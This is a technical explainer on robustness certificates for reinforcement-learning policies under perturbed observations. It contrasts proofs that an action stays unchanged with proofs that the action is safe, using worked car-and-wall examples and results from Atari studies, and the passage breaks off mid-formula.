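# Unchanged Actions and Safe Actions: What Robustness Certificates for Policies Prove

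## Policies, perturbed observations and certificates

A robustness certificate for a policy is a proof that bounded errors in an agent's observations cannot change some stated aspect of its behaviour. The agent is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The errors may come from an adversary who alters the input on purpose, or from sensor noise or outside interference, both of which *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) lists as frequent in real deployments. Most certificates prove that the agent's next action stays the same as long as the error is below a given size. Some guarantee a minimum total reward instead, and a few prove that the agent stays out of a set of dangerous states. A proof that the action stays the same does not show that the action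 was good.

### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for turning its input into an action. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over an episode, usually with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ so that later rewards count for less.

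Many of the policies that researchers certify are based on a Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and continues from there. With a finite list of actions, the agent can compute Q for each one and take the action with the highest value, which makes the policy "greedy". A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates these values. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) point out in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the term "Q-values" in this setting refers to the network's approximations. The action with the highest estimated value may therefore still be a poor one.

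When a policy chooses from a finite list of actions, "the same action" has a plain meaning. A continuous action, such as a steering angle, nearly always shifts a little when the input does. For continuous actions, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead gives an upper bound on how far the action can move.

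### Errors in the observation only

In a standard Markov decision process, the agent observes the true state, but a real agent relies on measurements that can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues model this by adding an adversary, ν, which replaces the state s in the agent's input with another state ν(s). The agent acts on ν(s), while the environment still responds to s. In their example, a car that locates itself by GPS hits a wall because the coordinates are wrong. The car's actual position is the true state, and the GPS reading is the observation, which is all the adversary can change. The same mathematics covers the worst error a sensor could make without an attacker.

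An adversary with no limits would make the problem trivial, so it may replace the correct observation only with one from a perturbation set B(s). Usually B(s) is a ball of radius ε around s. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change in each entry of the input to ε, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε. For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues use an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 1/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about one step of brightness on the usual 0–255 scale. Everett and colleagues allow a separate ε for each entry because positions, angles and joint torques have different scales and measurement errors.

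Errors this small can make a policy fail. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary DQN scored 21 at Pong, the maximum, on clean frames, and −21, the minimum, when an attack altered its input within that one step of brightness. Their paper also shows the mechanism in a simpler toy environment with three states, where the best policy gets a return of 100 from any starting state. An adversary that can report any state in place of any other can make the same policy always pick the action that gives no reward, for a return of 0, even though the environment and its rewards haven't changed.

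A certificate against observation errors does not cover changes in friction or mass, which alter how the environment responds. A separate literature on robust Markov decision processes deals with those changes. The certificate also does not cover an opponent who moves in the environment, because the opponent changes the true state.

### Surviving an attack and having a proof

Attacking a policy tests its robustness with relatively little computation. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from the correct observation and repeatedly changes it, within B(s), in the direction that most lowers the network's score for its original action relative to the others. If the attack finds no observation that changes the action, the result shows only that this particular attack failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make this point about image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness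 via Randomized Smoothing*. Stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that had passed this kind of test.

A certificate holds for every observation in B(s), including those that no attack has tested. Cohen and colleagues divide certification methods into exact and conservative. An exact method determines whether a harmful perturbation exists. A conservative method either proves that none exists or gives no answer, which can happen even when the classifier is robust. Most conservative methods compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set.

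Pong again shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with an added penalty that pushes the network to keep its top action fixed across B(s). One version estimated the worst case during training by running an attack, and the other computed a guaranteed upper bound on it. Both agents kept the full score of 21 under attack, but their action certification rates differed. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, a 2023 paper on policy networks with bounded sensitivity, defines this rate as the share of states visited in an unperturbed run at which the action provably cannot change within ε. The agent trained against the attack had a rate of 0, and the agent trained on the bound had a rate of 1.

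The first agent's rate of zero could mean either that the attack missed harmful perturbations or that the bounds were too loose to prove that the agent's actions stay the same. The rate alone therefore does not show that anyone can change those actions. The game RoadRunner gives a milder example. The agent trained on the bound had a rate of only 0.475, yet it scored around 44,700 both with and without the attack.

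A certificate also applies to one particular function, which may not be the one in use. Randomized smoothing, the technique in the paper by Cohen and colleagues, builds a new classifier that returns whichever answer the original gives most often when random noise is added to the input. It certifies the new classifier, with high probability because it relies on sampling. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), on agents that must plan routes around one another, reports "certified action stability" obtained this way. Smoothing cut the agents' success rate without attacks to about 65%, so the researchers say they deploy the unsmoothed policy, which has no certificate, and use the smoothed policy's certificate as a sanity check on how smooth the trained network is.

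### The missing label

Certification came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where the standard score is certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues define certified accuracy at radius r as the fraction of test images that the classifier gets right with a prediction that is certifiably constant within distance r. An image that the classifier gets wrong doesn't count, even if the prediction is certifiably constant. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier got 67% of test images right and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

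Side by side, the two scores look like this, where R is the certified radius, the perturbation size up to which the output provably stays the same:

certified accuracy at r = share of test images x with label y for which g(x) = y and R(x) ≥ r

action certification rate at ε = share of visited states s for which R(s) ≥ ε

The condition g(x) = y has no counterpart in the second line because the label y comes from whoever assembled the dataset, not from the classifier g, and a policy has no such label. Everett and colleagues explain that each input in supervised learning has a correct output, but the correct action in reinforcement learning is less clear because actions must be compared by their effect on the system. They also note that some wrong actions are far worse than others, whereas classification typically penalizes every wrong answer equally.

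Robust classification methods need a correct label, and when they are applied to policies, that label is usually the policy's own clean action, the one it takes on the unperturbed observation. Zhang and colleagues write that the setting resembles robust classification if one treats the network's top action as the "correct" label (the quotation marks are theirs). This works well for training because it makes the methods of robust classification available, but it is circular as a standard of correctness because the network is judged against its own output. Everett and colleagues instead have the agent choose the action whose lowest possible Q-value over the perturbation set is highest. This does compare actions by their consequences, but the Q-values are still the network's own estimates.

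### Invariance and safety

Take a true state s, its perturbation set B(s) and a policy π that gives one definite action for each observation. Action invariance at s is the condition

π(ŝ) = π(s) for every ŝ in B(s).

The usual certificate proves that a policy's action stays the same under any perturbation of the observation up to a given size. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a framework for certifying Q-learning agents, defines the robustness of the per-state action as the largest such size, and its algorithm computes a certified radius that is a lower bound on it. The paper also calls this robustness "stability/consistency", which describes the property more exactly than "robustness".

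Action safety at s is the condition

π(ŝ) ∈ Safe(s) for every ŝ in B(s),

where Safe(s) is the safe action set of the true state. To define that set one first needs a safety specification, which picks out the states that count as safe. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, then let Safe(s) contain each action whose possible next states all lie among the safe ones. Looking one step ahead is enough only if every safe state offers some safe action. A car doing 100 km/h one metre from a wall has not crashed yet, but no action will save it. Walter and colleagues rule such dead ends out by assumption, and Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by requiring that each state reached still has a verified safe action until the episode ends.

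Safe(s) depends on the true state s, never on the perturbed observation ŝ. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, stress this because safety is a property of the underlying situation, not of the pixels that depict it. They also note that earlier randomized smoothing certificates for reinforcement learning covered invariance or reward but not safety.

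The focus on invariance is partly explained by how much easier it is to check than safety. Checking invariance requires the network and the perturbation set B(s). Checking safety also requires a specification and a model that covers everything the environment might do. The specification is itself a choice, and Krasowski and colleagues note that practitioners often weaken it to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count against the agent.

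*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a robot that can move forward, left or right and has an obstacle directly ahead. Safety requires that no sensor error within the ball leads the robot to choose forward. The survey notes that robustness and safety may coincide at the level of a single decision. If the clean action is safe, invariance implies safety. But a safe policy need not be invariant, since the robot could turn left on one reading and right on another. The two conditions are equivalent when the clean action is the only safe one. If the clean action is unsafe, safety fails even without a perturbation, because B(s) contains s, but invariance may still hold.

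### A car and a wall

In a small numerical example, a car is d metres from a wall, and d is the true state. The car can "go", which moves it 2 m towards the wall, or "stop", which leaves it where it is. It crashes when d reaches 0, so it crashes if it goes when d is 2 or less. The outcome of each action is deterministic.

The car receives an observed distance that may differ from the true distance d by up to 1 m in either direction, so B(d) runs from d − 1 to d + 1 and ε is 1 m. At a true distance of 5 m, for instance, the reading can be anything from 4 m to 6 m.

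The safety specification is that d stays above 0. "Stop" is safe wherever the car has not already crashed, and "go" is safe only when d is greater than 2. Since the car can always stop, it can avoid a crash from any state where it has not already crashed, so checking one step ahead is enough to tell whether an action is safe. The specification does not require progress, so a car that never moves satisfies it.

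Three policies drive the car. Policy A ignores its input, policy B is a sensible rule with some margin, and policy C is B with its two actions swapped.

| Policy | Observed distance 4 m or more | Observed distance under 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| A | go | go |
| B | go | stop |
| C | stop | go |

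## How an unchanged action is proved

A proof that the action stays the same has to cover every observation in the perturbation set, which is usually infinite. Researchers mostly use one of two methods. Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs over the whole set at once. Randomized smoothing averages the outputs over random noise, because such an average can change only at a limited rate as the observation moves. Both methods rely on the margin, which is the Q-value of the chosen action minus that of another action. The chosen action stays the same as long as its margin over every other action is positive.

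### Pushing the perturbation set through the network

Each layer of a Q-network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants. Most layers then apply a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Everett and colleagues start with the lowest and highest value that each entry of the observation can take. From these they compute a lowest and highest value for every unit, layer by layer, up to the Q-values.

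The multiplications and additions are easy to bound, but the ReLUs are harder. If a ReLU's input is positive throughout the perturbation set, the ReLU is active and passes the input on unchanged. If the input is always negative, the ReLU is inactive and outputs 0. If the input can have either sign, the ReLU is undecided, and the bounds have to allow for both cases.

A network small enough to work by hand can drive the car from the previous section. Let x be the observed distance in metres. The network has two hidden units and two outputs:

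h₁ = ReLU(x − 3) and h₂ = ReLU(5 − x)

Q(go) = 2h₁ and Q(stop) = h₁ + h₂

The margin of "go" over "stop" is h₁ − h₂, which is positive above 4 m, zero at 4 m and negative below. The network chooses "go" when the two are tied, so it is policy B. If the true distance is 5.5 m and ε = 1 m, the reading can be anything from 4.5 m to 6.5 m.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 4.5 | 6.5 |
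| x − 3 (active) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 − x (undecided) | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q(go) = 2h₁ | 3 | 7 |
| Q(stop) = h₁ + h₂ | 1.5 | 4 |
| Margin = h₁ − h₂ | 1 | 3.5 |

The margin is at least 1, so the car goes on every reading from 4.5 m to 6.5 m, which completes the proof. The two Q-value rows alone would not have been enough, because Q(go) can be as low as 3 and Q(stop) as high as 4. These extremes occur at different readings. Q(go) is 3 only at 4.5 m, where Q(stop) is 2, and Q(stop) is 4 at 6.5 m, where Q(go) is 7. Writing the margin as a single expression before bounding it removes most of the error that comes from combining values from different readings.

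Zhang and colleagues bound the difference in this way, with the sign reversed. For each alternative action, they compute an upper limit on its Q-value minus that of the chosen action, over all of B(s). If no limit is above 0 and ties are settled in favour of the chosen action, the action cannot change. The tie rule is needed because a limit of exactly 0 allows a tie. The proof for the car needs this rule at a true distance of 5 m, where the lowest possible margin is 0.

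Repeating the same calculation with larger ε until the check fails gives a certified radius. At 5.5 m the lowest margin is 3 − 2ε for ε between 0.5 and 2.5, so the check holds up to ε = 1.5 m. This radius is exact, because a reading 1.5 m too low is 4 m, where policy B switches.

### Loose bounds and their cost

Simple intervals happen to give the exact margin in this network, but in a deep network they usually don't, because each layer's limits are the inputs to the next layer's calculation and the slack builds up. One remedy is to keep the observation x in the formula for longer. For an undecided ReLU, Everett and colleagues use two parallel straight lines, one never below the function and one never above it. In the car's network, the upper line for h₂ is 0.25 × (6.5 − x). Using it, Q(stop) is at most 0.75x − 1.375, which is 3.5 at a reading of 6.5 m, compared with 4 from the interval method.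 The bound is tighter because x stays in both terms, so a rise in one can offset a fall in the other.

Finding the exact limits of a ReLU network's outputs is an NP-complete problem, as Everett and colleagues point out, so it is too slow for many robots that must act in real time. According to Zhang and colleagues, approximating the limits with simple intervals takes about twice as much computation as running the network, while the tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower. They use a mixture of methods that is a few times slower than an ordinary run, and note that policy networks are typically small. All of these approximations are conservative, so a positive lowest margin proves that the action is unchanged, but a negative one does not prove that it can change.

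A researcher testing an agent in a simulator knows the correct observation and can centre the perturbation set on it. A deployed agent has only its reading, which may already be wrong, so the set has to be centred there. The difference matters little when the set is a ball of the same size everywhere, because if the reading is within ε of the correct observation, then the correct observation is within ε of the reading. A proof that the action is constant on the ball around the reading therefore proves that the agent is taking the action it would have taken on the correct observation. If a car reads 6.5 m, for example, its clean action is "go", because policy B chooses "go" everywhere from 5.5 m to 7.5 m.

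### Averaging over noise

Bound propagation needs access to the network's weights. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, which makes it usable on large networks, but it changes the policy. Wu and colleagues use it to find a certified radius, which is a lower bound on the robustness of the action in their Definition 1, the largest ℓ2 perturbation that leaves the action unchanged. Their method, local smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the observation and replaces each Q-value with its average over the noise:

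Q̃(s, a) = average of Q(s + Δ, a) over noise Δ

The smoothed policy π̃ takes the action with the highest Q̃. This method averages Q-values, whereas the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues counts how often each answer comes up.

Suppose the original Q-values all lie between V_min and V_max. Let q₁ be the smoothed value of the best action, rescaled so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1, and let q₂ be the rescaled value of the runner-up. Theorem 1 states that the action of π̃ cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

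r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

Wu and colleagues first show that each action's score, σΦ⁻¹(q), changes by at most the distance the observation moves. The steepest case is a Q-function that jumps from V_min to V_max at some boundary. Its rescaled average is Φ(distance to the boundary/σ), so applying σΦ⁻¹ gives back the distance, which changes at a rate of exactly 1. They then compare the two highest-scoring actions. If an adversary moves the observation by ‖δ‖, the best action's score falls by at most ‖δ‖ and the runner-up's rises by at most ‖δ‖. The best action stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖ is less than the gap between their scores, so the radius in the theorem is half that gap.

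With rescaled values of 0.8 and 0.6, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842 and Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253. Half their difference is 0.294, so the radius is about 0.29σ.

Raising σ enlarges the radius if the two values stay the same, but the added noise also blurs the observation, which tends to pull the two values together. Wu and colleagues found that a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all of their agents on Pong, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On Freeway, another Atari game, three robustly trained agents kept their normal score with σ as high as 4, but the radius of one of them shrank slightly at the largest σ values.

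These radii are in the ℓ2 norm, so they are not directly comparable with the ε of 1/255 per pixel used for bound propagation on Atari. With σ = 0.03, a radius of 0.29σ is about 0.009. Changing every colour value in a full 210 × 160 frame by 1/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.25, roughly 140 times that radius. The radius does cover a change of 2/255 to a single colour value.

### The value range and the samples

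A classifier's confidence always lies between 0 and 1, but the range of a Q-network's outputs isn't known in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate its bounds, V_min and V_max, by running the agent for some episodes and recording its Q-values. Because the estimate could miss the true extremes, they clip every output to the estimated range before averaging. The theorem therefore applies to the clipped network even if the estimate was poor.

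A poor estimate of the range does affect the size of the radius. Raw averages of 8 and 6 on a range from 0 to 10 give the values 0.8 and 0.6 above. If the estimated range were 0 to 20, the same averages would give 0.4 and 0.3, and the radius would fall to about 0.14σ. A range that is too narrow can also shrink the radius, because clipping may set both values to the same maximum and remove the gap between them.

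In the car example, the range of the Q-function's outputs can greatly affect the radius. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m and the true distance is 5.5 m. If a Q-function gives 1 to the action that policy B would take and 0 to the other, the smoothed values are 0.933 and 0.067, and the theorem yields a radius of 1.5 m, which is the exact answer. The two-unit network makes the same choices, but its smoothed values are about 5.0 and 2.7. Its outputs range from 0 to 14 for distances between 0 and 10 m, so the rescaled values are 0.36 and 0.19 and the radius is only 0.25 m. The smoothed policy switches at 4 m in both cases, but the theorem's radius must hold for the worst Q-function with those two averages, and the network is much smoother than that.

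The average over the noise is itself an estimate. Wu and colleagues draw m = 10,000 noisy copies of each observation and use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m bounded samples is likely to be from the true average. With their setting α = 0.05, the allowance is

Δ = (V_max − V_min) × √(ln(1/α) / 2m)

or about 1.2% of the range. The algorithm lowers the best action's value by Δ and raises the runner-up's by Δ before it computes the radius, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.788 and 0.612, and the radius shrinks from 0.29σ to about 0.26σ. With only 100 samples the allowance would be 12% of the range on each side, more than the gap of 0.2 can absorb, and the algorithm would certify nothing.

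Each of the two allowances has up to a 5% chance of being too small, so the certificate holds only at a confidence level that applies to each state separately. A few certificates in a 500-step test episode could be wrong, although Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and the true error rate is probably much lower.

Sampling also affects the agent in operation, because the theorem concerns the exact averages and the agent estimates them from a finite sample. If a perturbed observation is close to the edge of the certified radius, the two smoothed values may be nearly equal, and the agent can pick the wrong action. Cohen and colleagues let their classifier abstain when the vote is too close. An agent in the middle of an episode has to act, so the algorithm of Wu and colleagues takes the action with the highest sampled average, whether or not it could certify that action.

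### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, where a proof of no change at all is out of reach, Zhang and colleagues use bound propagation to find a U with

‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U for every ŝ in B(s).

For policies that draw their action at random around a mean, the limit applies to the mean.

Suppose the car could choose how far to move and always moved half the observed distance. A reading that is wrong by up to 1 m would then change the move by up to 0.5 m, so U = 0.5 m at every distance. At 5.5 m from the wall, the car moves between 2.25 m and 3.25 m and is in no danger. At 0.8 m, where U is the same, its clean move is 0.4 m, but a reading of 1.8 m leads to a move of 0.9 m and a crash.

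With a finite list of actions, the proof has a natural pass mark because the action either changes or it doesn't, but a limit on how far an action can move has no such mark. Zhang and colleagues report that their training method made U a few times smaller than in ordinary agents in all five of their control tasks. This supports comparing agents trained on the same task, but how small U would have to be depends on how the environment responds to a slightly different action. They say this effect is hard to bound in all but the simplest environments and leave it to future work.

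### The action certification rate

Each of these proofs concerns one state. The action certification rate is the share of steps in an unperturbed run at which the check succeeds for a given ε. Wu and colleagues compute the same quantity from their radii and call it the certified ratio. Their public leaderboard also plots the radius at every time step.

The rate depends on ε and on the run, so it is hard to interpret without ε and the length of the run. Under policy B, a car that starts at 9.5 m passes through 7.5 m and 5.5 m and stops at 3.5 m. Policy B switches at 4 m, so a reading error of up to ε = 1 m cannot change its action at 9.5, 7.5 or 5.5 m. At 3.5 m the action can change, because a reading of 4.5 m would make the car go. If the run ends after four steps, the rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If it lasts ten steps, the car spends seven of them at 3.5 m and the rate is 30%. With ε = 0.4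 m, the rate is 100% in both runs.

As with the Pong agent whose rate was 0, a certificate can be missing because the bound is loose or because the action really changes. At 5.5 m, the interval method gave the car a lowest margin of −1 when it bounded the two Q-values separately, although the car goes on every possible reading. At 4.5 m, the method that bounds the margin directly also gives −1, but there a reading of 3.5 m really does make the car stop. Both states would count as failures, and it is impossible to tell from the number alone which action changes. In smoothing, too few samples or a badly estimated range can also cause a missing certificate.

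Even a real change of action may be harmless. Wu and colleagues found that in Pong, the radius repeatedly shrinks while the ball is flying towards the opponent and grows as it comes back to the agent. They attribute this to the fact that when the ball is far away, no action is much better than any other. The Q-values are then close together, so a small perturbation can change which action has the highest value, with little effect on the score. An agent that keeps its full score under attack may therefore still have changed some of its actions.

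The rate also covers only the states that the agent visited in the unperturbed run. If an adversary can change the action at even one of them, the next state may be one that nobody checked. Zhang and colleagues add that Atari games start from random conditions and that checking all of them is impractical. They compare this with certified image classifiers, whose guarantees in practice also cover only a particular test set.

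### What goes into the proof

The formulas above fix exactly what each method needs to know.

| Item | Bound propagation | Local smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| The Q-network | yes | yes |
| The observation | yes | yes |
| ε | yes | only to compare with the radius |
| Noise level σ, number of samples, α | no | yes |
| Value range | no | yes, estimated |
| Transition function | no | no |
| True reward | no | no |
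| Unsafe states | no | no |

The environment does have some indirect influence. The reward shaped the network's weights during training, and the transition function affects which states a test run visits and therefore the action certification rate. In smoothing, the estimated value range comes from episodes in the environment. But once the network, the observation and the settings are fixed, neither method uses the environment.

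On an icy road, for instance, "go" might move the car 6 m instead of 2 m. A car 5.5 m from the wall would hit it, although on a dry road it would stop safely short. The network, the observation and the ε of 1 m are the same on both roads, so bound propagation finds a lowest margin of 1 and certifies "go" on both. A tighter bound or a larger sample would not help, because any method that uses only these inputs must return the same result for both roads.

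## Why a policy that always does the wrong thing can pass

On the icy road, a certified "go" ended in a crash because the environment had changed. A certified "go" can also end in a crash on a dry road, even if the environment stays the same and every reading is correct. Suppose the car starts 10 m from the wall. As before, each "go" moves it 2 m and a reading can be wrong by up to 1 m.

Policy A always goes. The car passes through true distances of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 m, and its fifth move takes it into the wall. Because the action is "go" for every reading, a reading error of up to 1 m provably cannot change it at any of the five distances. The action certification rate is therefore 100%, and the certified radius is unlimited.

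Policy B stops on readings under 4 m. When its readings are correct, it makes the same first four moves and then stops at 2 m.

| True distance | Possible readings | What policy B may do | Provably unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9 to 11 m | go | yes |
| 8 m | 7 to 9 m | go | yes |
| 6 m | 5 to 7 m | go | yes |
| 4 m | 3 to 5 m | go or stop | no |
| 2 m | 1 to 3 m | stop | yes |

B's rate is 80%, and the one failure is harmless. At 4 m the car either moves forward to 2 m or stays where it is, so at worst, bad readings keep it at 4 m forever. B cannot crash from any starting distance, because it goes only on a reading of at least 4 m. The true distance is then at least 3 m, which leaves at least 1 m after the move.

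A fourth policy, D, goes whenever the reading is above 2 m, with no allowance for error. On correct readings it drives exactly as B does. Its proof fails only at 2 m, where readings can range from 1 m to 3 m, so its rate over the five states is also 80%. But only D can crash, because when the car is at 2 m, a reading of 2.5 m sends it into the wall. Their rates differ over a longer run because both cars wait at 2 m, where D's proof fails at every step and B's holds. After ten steps B's rate is 90% and D's is 40%. Policy A's rate was still 100% when its run ended at the wall.

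### Swapping the outputs

Policy C is policy B with the two actions swapped. At 2 m, B stops and C goes for every reading that is wrong by less than 2 m. The two policies therefore have the same certified radius at that distance, even though B's certified action leaves the car where it is and C's drives it into the wall.

This works for any policy with a finite list of actions. Let τ be a one-to-one relabelling of the actions, and let π′ be the policy that takes τ(π(ŝ)) on observation ŝ. Since τ never turns two different actions into the same one,

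π′(ŝ) = π′(s) exactly when π(ŝ) = π(s).

The two policies change their action at the same observations, so the largest perturbation that leaves the action unchanged is the same for both at every state.

The computed certificates also carry over. In bound propagation, relabelling only reorders the outputs of the network's last layer, so the margins keep the same values and the check succeeds for the same values of ε, as long as the rule for ties follows the relabelling. In smoothing, the radius formula in Wu and colleagues' *CROP* does not depend on which actions have the two highest smoothed Q-values. The relabelled agent may visit different states, so a fresh estimate of the value range could differ slightly, but with the same range the radius is identical.

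The swap doesn't change Safe(s), because Safe(s) depends on the road and the wall. At 10 m it contains both actions, so the swap does no harm. At 2 m it contains only "stop".

A policy with six actions has 720 relabellings, counting the original, and all of them have the same exact radius at every state. At most a few of them are likely to be any good. Certified accuracy for classifiers, by contrast, depends on whether the answers are right as well as robust. If a two-class classifier has a certified accuracy of 90%, swapping its outputs lowers this to at most 10%, because every certified right answer becomes a certified wrong one.

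The action certification rate behaves a little differently from the radii because it covers the states each policy visits in its own run. Starting from 10 m, policy C stops immediately and stays there, so it neither crashes nor makes progress. Its rate is 100%, higher than B's. Starting from 2 m, its rate is also 100%, even though its only action, which is provably unchanged, causes a crash.

A relabelling that merges actions can make a policy depend less on its input, but it never reduces the exact radius, because merging cannot create new differences between the actions chosen for different observations. If both "go" and "stop" become "go", policy B turns into policy A, and its radius on the way to the wall grows from at most 6 m to unlimited.

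### Invariant or not, safe or not

The four policies supply an example of every combination of action invariance and action safety, all with reading errors of up to 1 m.

| | Safe on every possible reading | Unsafe on at least one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same action on every reading | B at 2 m always stops | C at 2 m always goes and crashes |
| Action depends on the reading | B at 4 m goes or stops, and both are safe | D at 2 m stops on some readings and crashes on others |

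An invariance certificate can show that a policy's action doesn't change (the row), but not that the action is safe (the column). Attacks that search for a changed action have the same limit. For example, projected gradient descent would find no changed action for policy C at 2 m.

Ordinary testing is better at catching C than D. C's action is wrong even on the correct reading, so a single test drive that reaches 2 m exposes it, but C never gets there from 10 m. D passes every test drive with correct readings.

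### An environment where it pays to ignore the input

In the three-state environment of Zhang and colleagues, one policy is wrong at every step. An adversary can report any state in place of any other. The states form a circle, and at each step the agent either stays where it is or moves to the next state. It earns 1 for leaving the first state and 1 each time it stays in the second or third. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100.

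Without an adversary, the best policy moves on from the first state and stays in the others. Three simple policies ignore their observations, so unlike that policy, they do no worse when the adversary is present.

| Policy | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Return from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

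An agent that starts in the first state and always stays takes the unrewarded action at every step. No perturbation can change what it does, so its certification rate is 100% and its return is 0. If it starts in the second state, the same policy has the same certificates but earns the highest possible return. The coin-tosser's actions vary, but its probabilities stay at 50:50 whatever it observes.

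Zhang and colleagues built the example to prove a different point, that under this kind of attack there may be no policy that is best from every state. Six of the eight deterministic policies react to the observation, and the adversary can hold each of them to a return of 0 from every state. The other two are in the table, and each does worse than the coin toss from at least one state. A randomized policy can't be best from every state either. To get a return of 100 from the second and third states, the agent must always stay there. But if it ever moves on in the first state, the adversary can show it the first state when it is really in the second or third, and it will sometimes leave.

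The adversary in this example is far stronger than one that can shift a pixel by 1/255, but a small perturbation set has a similar effect if the certificate has to hold everywhere. Suppose the car's action is provably unchanged within 1 m of every distance from 0 to 10 m. The action at 10 m must then equal the action at 9 m, and so on down to the wall, so the policy must be "always go" or "always stop". Any policy that switches between the two has uncertified distances around the switching point. For policy B, these lie between 3 m and 5 m.

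A policy that responds to its input can still have a rate of 100% if it never visits such a band. Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent with a rate of 1.000 must be a policy of this kind, since it could hardly win every point with a fixed action. When it takes different actions on two certified frames, those frames must differ by more than 2/255 in at least one pixel value, because otherwise their perturbation sets would overlap.

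### What the Atari agents show

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN), on four Atari games. They trained each agent for six million frames and used an ε of 1/255. The method's penalty for actions that can change has the same two versions as in Pong, one based on an attack and the other on a guaranteed bound.

They compared SA-DQN with an ordinary DQN, a DQN that was attacked on half of its training frames, and an earlier imitation method that uses certified training for classifiers to train a network to predict a DQN's actions. Most of the agents faced an attack of 10 gradient steps, but the published scores for the imitation method come from a weaker attack of 4 steps. Each cell gives the average score without and with an attack, followed by the action certification rate.

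| Training method | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 / −21 / 0 | 34.0 / 0 / 0 | 1308 / 56 / 0 |
| DQN, attacks on half the frames | 10.1 / −21 / 0 | 25.4 / 0 / 0 | 1126 / 9 / 0 |
| Imitation | 19.7 / 18.1 / not given | 32.9 / 32.5 / not given | 239 / 191 / not given |
| SA-DQN, attack version | 21 / 21 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 / 0 | 1245 / 1006 / 0 |
| SA-DQN, bound version | 21 / 21 / 1.000 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 1.000 | 1235 / 1232 / 0.984 |

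In the fourth game, RoadRunner, the attack-trained version of SA-DQN had a certification rate of 0, and its score fell from about 34,000 to 20,400 under attack. The bound-trained version had a rate of 0.475, and its score did not fall. Zhang and colleagues also tried a 50-step attack on the bound-trained agents, but this did not reduce their scores any further.

Agents with a rate of 0 can behave in almost any way under attack. Of these, the attack-trained Pong agent lost none of its score, the attack-trained BankHeist agent lost about a fifth, and the ordinary BankHeist agent lost nearly all of it.

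A rate of 1.000 is stronger evidence, but only of consistency. On Freeway, the fully certified agent scored 30 with or without the attack, while the ordinary DQN scored 34 on clean frames. The certificates prove that the agent will keep making the same choices, but those choices scored about 12% lower than the DQN's. Someone who expects no interference would be better off with the ordinary DQN.

None of these agents is both fully certified and bad at its game, because every method in the table also trained on the game's score or on the actions of an agent trained on that score. But such an agent would be easy to make. Swapping the "up" and "down" outputs of the bound-trained Pong agent would preserve the certificate for every frame it was tested on. The paddle would move away from the ball, and the agent would presumably lose nearly every point.

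The gap between 0 and 1.000 for two Pong agents with the same score probably comes more from how they were trained than from how they play. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe the same pattern in image classifiers. Training on the verification bounds can greatly raise certified accuracy, even when those bounds are loose on ordinarily trained networks. A rate may therefore be high partly because training made the network easy to verify. They also avoid the term "certified defense", which others use for this kind of training, because the training gives no certificates for data that nobody has checked.

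### Training for an unchanged action

The SA-DQN penalty takes the network's own choice as the standard. Let a*(s) be the action with the highest Q-value on the unperturbed observation. The penalty for a batch of states is

R = sum over s of max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a*(s) of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*(s))], −c }

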